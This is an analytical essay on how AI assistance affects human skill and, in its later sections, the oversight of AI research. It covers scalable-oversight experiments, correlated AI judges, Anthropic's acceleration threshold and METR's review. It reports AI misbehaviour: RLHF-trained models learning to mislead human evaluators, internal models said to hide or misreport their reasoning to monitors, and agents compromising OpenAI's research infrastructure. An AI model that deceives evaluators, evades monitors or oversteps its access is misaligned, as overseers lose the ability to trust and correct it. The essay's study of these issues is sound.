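*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when AI can do the learner's work. The two researchers, who were working with Anthropic, recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

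The developers who had used AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz, and the others about 65 percent. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent, slightly less than the 17 percent in Anthropic's summary of the trial. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

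The group without AI took only about two minutes longer on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, 4 of the 26 people in that group ran out of time, while everyone with AI completed both programs.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
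| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. The two best scorers let AI write the code, as the first group did, but then checked that they understood it. Having AI write the code may matter less than what the person does next. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with.

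A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao describes, avoids that problem because the researchers decided which kind of AI the students got. An ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on maths practice by 48 percent but lowered their grades by 17 percent on later exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades. This is better evidence that the form of help matters, though school maths is very different from AI research.

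The programming trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later or learned over several projects. The assistant was also much weaker than the agents builders now use. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people spend less time working out what to ask. In their early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

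### Beginners and experts

The developers in that trial failed to gain a skill that others gained. People can also lose a skill they already had, which is called deskilling, and the best-known example comes from medicine. Yao reports that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 percent afterwards, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused all of the drop.

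Call-centre workers, by contrast, seem to have learned from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI assistant stopped working, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. The results may differ because the call-centre assistant showed workers good answers they could remember and reuse, whereas the medical AI did some of the looking for its users.

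In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in 2026, which Yao also summarises, Autor and colleagues found that AI improved lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had previously had it did better than colleagues who never had. Junior lawyers who had previously had AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster, but did work that others would have learned from doing themselves. A company that tracks only average performance could therefore miss junior staff who are falling behind.

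Yao looked for the same split among competitive programmers. He followed 10,419 users of the practice and contest website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, users with stronger signs improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs went with about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain in that period.

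Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who joined in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores there, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which he says admit people who use AI to support their practice and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. This is plausible, but programmers who had simply become more skilled could show the same supposed signs of AI use. The ratings also come from unsupervised contests, so AI may have inflated some of them.

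### What Anthropic's staff noticed

AI builders have reported both learning from AI and coming to depend on it. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of the 132 engineers and researchers who answered its August 2025 survey. Many were working in areas they would previously have avoided. One engineer who normally worked on server software built a complex user interface with Claude. When the surprised designers asked whether he had made it, he said that Claude had and that he had only written the prompts.

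AI clearly extended what the engineer could build, but the engineer might not have been able to build a second interface without it. Others said they had learned faster because they could try out more ideas. One said that building, meeting and revising used to take a couple of weeks and now took a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room to comment.

Several people worried that their knowledge would become shallower. When engineers trace a difficult bug themselves, they read a lot of unrelated code and documentation, which teaches them how the system works. Claude takes them straight to the problem, so they miss this. One person could instantly recall details of older tools in conversation but had to ask AI about newer ones. Some also worried that they would lose the skills they needed to supervise Claude.

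Mentoring changed as well. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. But a junior who never talks to colleagues may have no one to notice when they are asking the wrong question.

Some staff weren't worried. One said he was definitely losing skills but could recover them if he ever needed to. Another said that "getting rusty" matters only if programming goes back to how it was before AI, which he didn't expect.

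These are opinions, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. At the time, more than half of the staff said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so they were still getting a lot of practice. Later staff may get much less practice because their agents do far more.

### Experts who took over a machine's proof

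Mathematicians and computer scientists now face an extreme version of the problem, since AI can give them results they didn't know how to reach. In October 2026, Claude found faster methods for two famous problems. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The standard method takes time that grows with the square of the list's length. The other is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the standard method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower those exponents.

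*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The practical saving is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save less than 2 percent of the running time, even if the method added no other overhead. But the paper disproves assumptions that many other results relied on.

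Claude discovered the central algorithm. The two authors then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, and to find further uses for it. They were unusually well prepared because they had tried similar approaches without success, and they explain in their paper why this one works. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers, but skips calculations that contribute only to entries that aren't needed. Most fast multiplication methods wouldn't allow this, and the authors identify the features of one old algebraic identity that make it possible.

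Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, had reduced the idea to a short rule. Suppose each entry of the answer is the sum of two products. Calculating every entry separately takes two multiplications per entry. Their rule uses one multiplication that belongs to that entry alone and six from a pool that many entries share. The average cost per entry is

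1 + 6/k

where k is a whole number that they can choose. At k = 81, the smallest value their proof allows, this is about 1.07 multiplications instead of 2. Repeating the rule on smaller and smaller blocks multiplies the saving. Their exponents are weaker than the original ones, but a student could follow the argument and apply the rule elsewhere.

These experts seem to have learned something from the AI. They can say which feature of the method matters and have listed questions for others to pursue. However, Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications and refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, so their paper isn't a clean test of what people can do alone. The experts also needed years of training to be able to absorb the result this quickly. Someone who had used AI for all their earlier proofs might have confirmed that this one was correct without learning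 anything from it.

### When a loss of skill matters

Across these studies, people are more likely to learn if they still do the thinking the skill requires. They can use AI to test their own ideas, or work out why its answer is right. The maths experiment is the best evidence that this link is causal, and the study of patent lawyers suggests that learning this way is easier for people who already know the field. Having to perform later without AI probably helps too, as it does for Go players, but none of these studies separates that effect from the others.

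A builder whose retained skill falls may still have gained overall. The invented engineer took ten hours to build a tool before AI, five with it and eleven alone afterwards. If AI is available for a share p of such jobs, her average time is

5p + 11(1 − p)

This is less than ten hours whenever p is above one sixth. She could lose access to AI for most of her jobs and still be better off, so she has gained by the definition of effective intelligence.

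The calculation changes if she needs the lost skill to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose one AI-built tool in ten has a serious flaw, and each flaw she misses wastes 200 hours of later work. While she is in practice, she catches 80 percent of the flaws, so missed flaws add an average of 4 hours per tool, for a total of 9. Once she is out of practice, she catches only 40 percent. Missed flaws then add 12 hours, for a total of 17, and she would do better without AI. If a missed flaw wasted only 40 hours, the total would be 7.4 hours even when she was out of practice, and AI would still save her time.

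Which skills she loses therefore matters a great deal. Forgetting the exact commands for drawing a chart does almost no harm, since AI can supply them and she can see whether the chart is right. Losing the ability to tell why a result looks wrong could harm her work more than AI helps it. The trial with programmers is worrying because the largest gap was in finding errors.

Some of Anthropic's engineers stay in practice by occasionally doing tasks by hand that they know Claude could do. If the engineer did this with one tool in ten, ten tools would take her 55 hours instead of 50. The extra five hours are a small addition if they preserve her ability to catch flaws, but nobody has measured how much practice is enough.

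## What the gain means for human control

The people who build AI are among those best placed to check it, so their ability to catch flaws affects human control of AI as well as their own productivity. I. J. Good thought that people could stop inventing once they had built an ultraintelligent machine, but only if it helped them keep it under control. A hopeful argument applies the same idea to today's models. If AI makes builders better at understanding and checking AI, and this help improves as fast as the models do, people need not fall further behind the systems they oversee, even if their unaided ability never changes.

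This argument treats the overseer as a person together with their tools, as Engelbart treated the writer. It works only if AI helps people judge work about as much as it helps them produce it. The help also has to be reliable, even though it comes from the kind of system they are judging, and people have to notice when it is unreliable.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the research and exercising informed control over it. They list several ways AI could narrow the gap. It could take over routine tasks and leave people more time for checking. AI agents also produce extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not accept.

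Their analogy is with programming languages. Programmers who stopped writing in assembly, a language close to the chip's own instructions, could build more complex software that still did roughly what they intended. This is a good precedent for the hopeful argument, but translating a programming language into assembly follows fixed rules and rarely goes wrong. A builder who gives a new model a vague request has much less assurance that the result will match what they intended.

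### More work to check

AI can make each reviewer better and still leave more flaws undetected. Imagine a team that makes 100 changes to its code each week, 10 of them flawed. Its reviewers have 100 hours, spend an hour on each change and catch 80 percent of the flaws, so they miss two.

With AI, the team makes 800 changes a week and only 5 percent are flawed. The reviewers work three times as fast at the same standard, so they can now check 300 changes and catch 12 of the roughly 15 flaws in them. Nobody checks the other 500, which contain 25 flaws, so 28 get through in total. If an AI reviewer checks those 500 and catches a third of the flaws, roughly the share Claude caught in Anthropic's test on past bugs, about 20 still get through.

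The team could do better by choosing which changes to review, since a flaw in a chart matters less than one in a training run. But Chan and colleagues point out that faster progress makes individual decisions more consequential, because approving the next model may mean approving a larger jump in ability. And a company may use the time AI saves to make its models more capable, which gives people more to oversee.

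Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, and that people may find these processes difficult to understand and control. The warning appears in a stock market filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

### Experiments with aided judges

Several experiments have tested whether AI can help a less able judge. The best-known ones date from 2024 and used far weaker models than builders have now, so their designs are more useful than their exact scores.

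In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to review code written by another model. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they contributed mostly by filtering its output.

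In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine.

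| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it suggests that debate could improve along with the models. But these judges could have understood the text and simply didn't have it, so a genuine quotation gave them something to rely on. An AI builder usually has the opposite problem, because she can open every file but may not be able to follow what is in it.

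*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) came closer to her situation by having weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when only the debaters could read the text. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering alone. This is probably the most important weakness in the evidence for debate.

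The hopeful argument also requires the help to keep working over many generations of models. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper calculates how often such a chain would succeed, based on how models of different strength perform against each other in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 10 points in every 11 games, the calculated success rate was about 52 percent for debate and 10 percent for finding a backdoor hidden in code. Both rates fell further as the gap grew.

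These calculations use simplified games, so the exact rates may not carry over to real research. The difficulty with long chains is more general. Small steps are easier to oversee than large ones, but a chain needs more of them. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, ten in a row succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

### Help from the kind of system being checked

A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a piece of research contains 100 flaws and an AI checker catches 80. A second checker that is equally good and makes independent mistakes would catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. If the second checker misses exactly the same flaws as the first, all 20 remain, even though both checkers have approved the work.

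Real models fall somewhere in between, and they may be moving in the wrong direction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as their capabilities increase. In practice, this can look like Hsu's paper on quantum mechanics, where AI checkers, the author and the reviewers all missed that the test was the wrong one.

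AI companies already ask their models for this sort of help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. Claude may well notice gaps that tired human reviewers would miss. But if Claude had a serious fault that Anthropic had not discovered, the company could not rely on Claude's review to reveal it.

Training can also make a model's mistakes harder to see. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their answers, which rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, the training made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted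 incorrect answers rose by 24 percent on reading questions and 18 percent on programming.

Some people at AI companies think this problem is now serious. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or misreport it to human monitors. If these accounts are right, the detailed records that should make AI easier to oversee than people become less useful. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully." The sources are anonymous and give no measurements, so we cannot tell how common the behaviour is.

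A builder who can't follow the work can still test the AI's help with it. She can plant known flaws in the work and count how many she finds with the AI's assistance. She can also ask for evidence she can check herself, such as a program that fails in the way the AI predicts, or a formal proof that a computer can verify. Chan and colleagues propose that companies review past work to find which errors their oversight missed. These methods all work better for familiar kinds of flaws than for new ones.

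On present evidence, AI can keep an overseer's judgement close to the model's ability when it points her to something she can check. There is little evidence that it can do so on open-ended questions where she has to trust the AI's explanation, and many questions about whether a model is safe are of this kind.

### Whether safety research gains as much

AI also helps safety researchers, and if it helped them as much as it helps everyone else, they might solve some of these problems in time. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An engineer who tries a new training method can see whether the benchmark score goes up, but a researcher who tries to make a model more honest and then sees fewer lies may not be able to tell whether the model has stopped lying or become better at concealing its lies.

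Some safety work does have a clear measure of success, and AI helps with it a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run from April to September.

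An attack on a safeguard either works or it doesn't, so an AI can try thousands and learn from the results. The agents had a similarly clear score when they outperformed two Anthropic researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. AI seems to help most with the parts of safety research that resemble capability research, which may not be the parts that limit how safe the models are.

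Companies can more easily report how much safety work their agents do than what that work achieves. According to OpenAI's September figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour across the company's research as a whole. By October the comparable figure was about 5.7, but this 84 percent increase does not show that OpenAI's research became 84 percent faster.

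The same caution applies to safety. If a team's agents go from running 20 safety tests a month to 40, the team's useful output may less than double. If the team ran the most informative tests first, the extra 20 may find only half as many problems as the first 20, so useful output rises by a factor of 1.5. It rises by less if staff have time to read only 25 reports properly. Part of the measured growth may also come from better record-keeping. Even a true doubling would leave safety further behind if the rest of the company had tripled its output.

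A company can compensate by moving researchers to safety work. Suppose 10 percent of its researchers work on safety, and AI makes them 1.5 times as productive but makes the other researchers three times as productive. To keep the same ratio of safety work to other research, the company would have to raise the safety share to about 18 percent of its researchers. Nobody knows whether the old ratio was enough, or whether it would still be enough for more capable models.

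Companies could find out how unequal the gains are by asking safety and capability researchers the same questions about uplift, and ideally by also running trials on both kinds of task. Chan and colleagues suggest surveys and trials, but they count surveys among the easiest methods and say trials take significantly more effort. METR saw internal Anthropic surveys of uplift broken down by team, so Anthropic may already have rough figures, but it has not published them.

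### A threshold for doubled progress

If oversight can't be relied on to keep up with faster progress, it is important to know how fast progress is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage risks as its models improve, sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Zinner explains that the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

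A doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, rather than more staff or chips, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with its own fastest sustained progress without such help, so a recovery from an unusually slow period shouldn't be enough. Because the threshold is for research speedup, researchers could be three times as productive without crossing it. On the formulas discussed earlier, doubling the pace takes an uplift of at least 3.5 when computing power is fixed.

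Opinions on where Anthropic stands changed quickly during 2026:

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic puts itself "well short of" a doubling caused by AI |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold |
| November, after METR's findings | Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it |
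| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The threshold was closer than the August statement suggested. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Crossing the threshold is an early warning and doesn't mean that a model is about to cause a disaster.

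Cotra based her conclusion on METR's report and Anthropic's policy. In the passage that thezvi quotes, she wrote that it "looks like" the company had crossed the threshold, but she gave no calculation. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, which is slightly below 2, and the confidence interval extends well to either side. That estimate alone can't establish whether the company had crossed the threshold.

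Five days after METR published, Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra by different reasoning. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Anthropic told investors that it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This explains how it could say that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold and, a day later, that the company had. The announcement is strong evidence that Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue, but it doesn't confirm that the measured pace had already doubled.

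Some of the apparent change since April may come from a revision to the rule. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous risk report, so the April and November statements may refer to different versions of the threshold.

It makes sense to let expectations count because measured results arrive late. Suppose researchers find a better training method in March, use it in a model that finishes training in July, and see the scores in August. They then need several more models to tell a new trend from a lucky result. By then the company has been working at the faster pace for most of a year. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

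Crossing the threshold does not oblige the company to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now calls for closer oversight instead. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also plans more systematic tests of its models. Much of this oversight relies on AI to help people monitor AI, so its success depends on how far the hopeful argument is correct.

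In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive goes further and proposes legislation (Amodei, 2026). It would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators working inside companies. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A legal speed limit would have the same problem as Anthropic's threshold, because regulators would have to know the pace of development early enough to act on it.

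They would also have to decide what to limit. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August over their possible hacking abilities, the chips assigned to them fell about 59 percent the following week. Chips for other kinds of model rose about 17 percent, making up for most of the drop. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

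### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Outside reviewers have already improved Anthropic's account of itself. METR found that the company's February risk report had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, which matters because the main conclusion rests on 16 people. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. It agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

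METR could make this judgement because it saw more than the public did, including readers of its November findings. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

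Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because if one technique explains much of the speedup, publishing it could spread the acceleration that worries METR.

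But the more a discovery speeds up research, the stronger the case for hiding it and the more outside checking matters. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy and decides how much to keep secret. Its November decision is even harder to check than its earlier ones because it depends on forecasts. METR could examine the scores of existing models, but Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not discuss. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

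Outsiders could check more without every detail becoming public. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with combined figures for the whole industry. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, and Amodei says it has begun working with evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to disclose progress towards recursive self-improvement, so that rivals would have to reveal as much as it does.

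### When the largest gains stay inside a few companies

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain from working with a model that nobody outside the company can use, according to The Indian Express. The figure is probably much too high, but if there is any real gain, builders at a few companies are gaining abilities that other researchers don't have.

The difference could become permanent. In August Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By late November, Mills found people at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep all future frontier models for internal use. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

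Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. It does less to reduce the risk that the company loses control, because staff would still use the model to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills something similar, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July, OpenAI had to shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which happened without any release.

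Robin Hanson thinks that rivals speed up together because ideas leak, but this depends partly on companies selling what they build. If they keep their best models to themselves, one company could pull steadily ahead, though nobody yet knows whether this is happening. Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong unreleased models, so they may be keeping pace with each other while leaving everyone else behind.

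Fewer people would then make the important decisions. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most human researchers, control over dangerous capabilities could pass to a handful of people with few checks on them. Companies could soften the effect through an option Mills describes, in which they keep the underlying models to themselves but share the benefits through products for science, mathematics and business. Customers would get useful results, but independent researchers would have less opportunity to learn what the models are like.

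Regulators, academics and independent evaluators would also have to use weaker systems to judge the strongest ones. Evaluators working inside a company could use its internal models, which would give them the same tools as the staff but also expose them to the same blind spots. Using a rival's model would provide a more independent check, but if the rival also keeps its best models private, the evaluators would have to use an older one.
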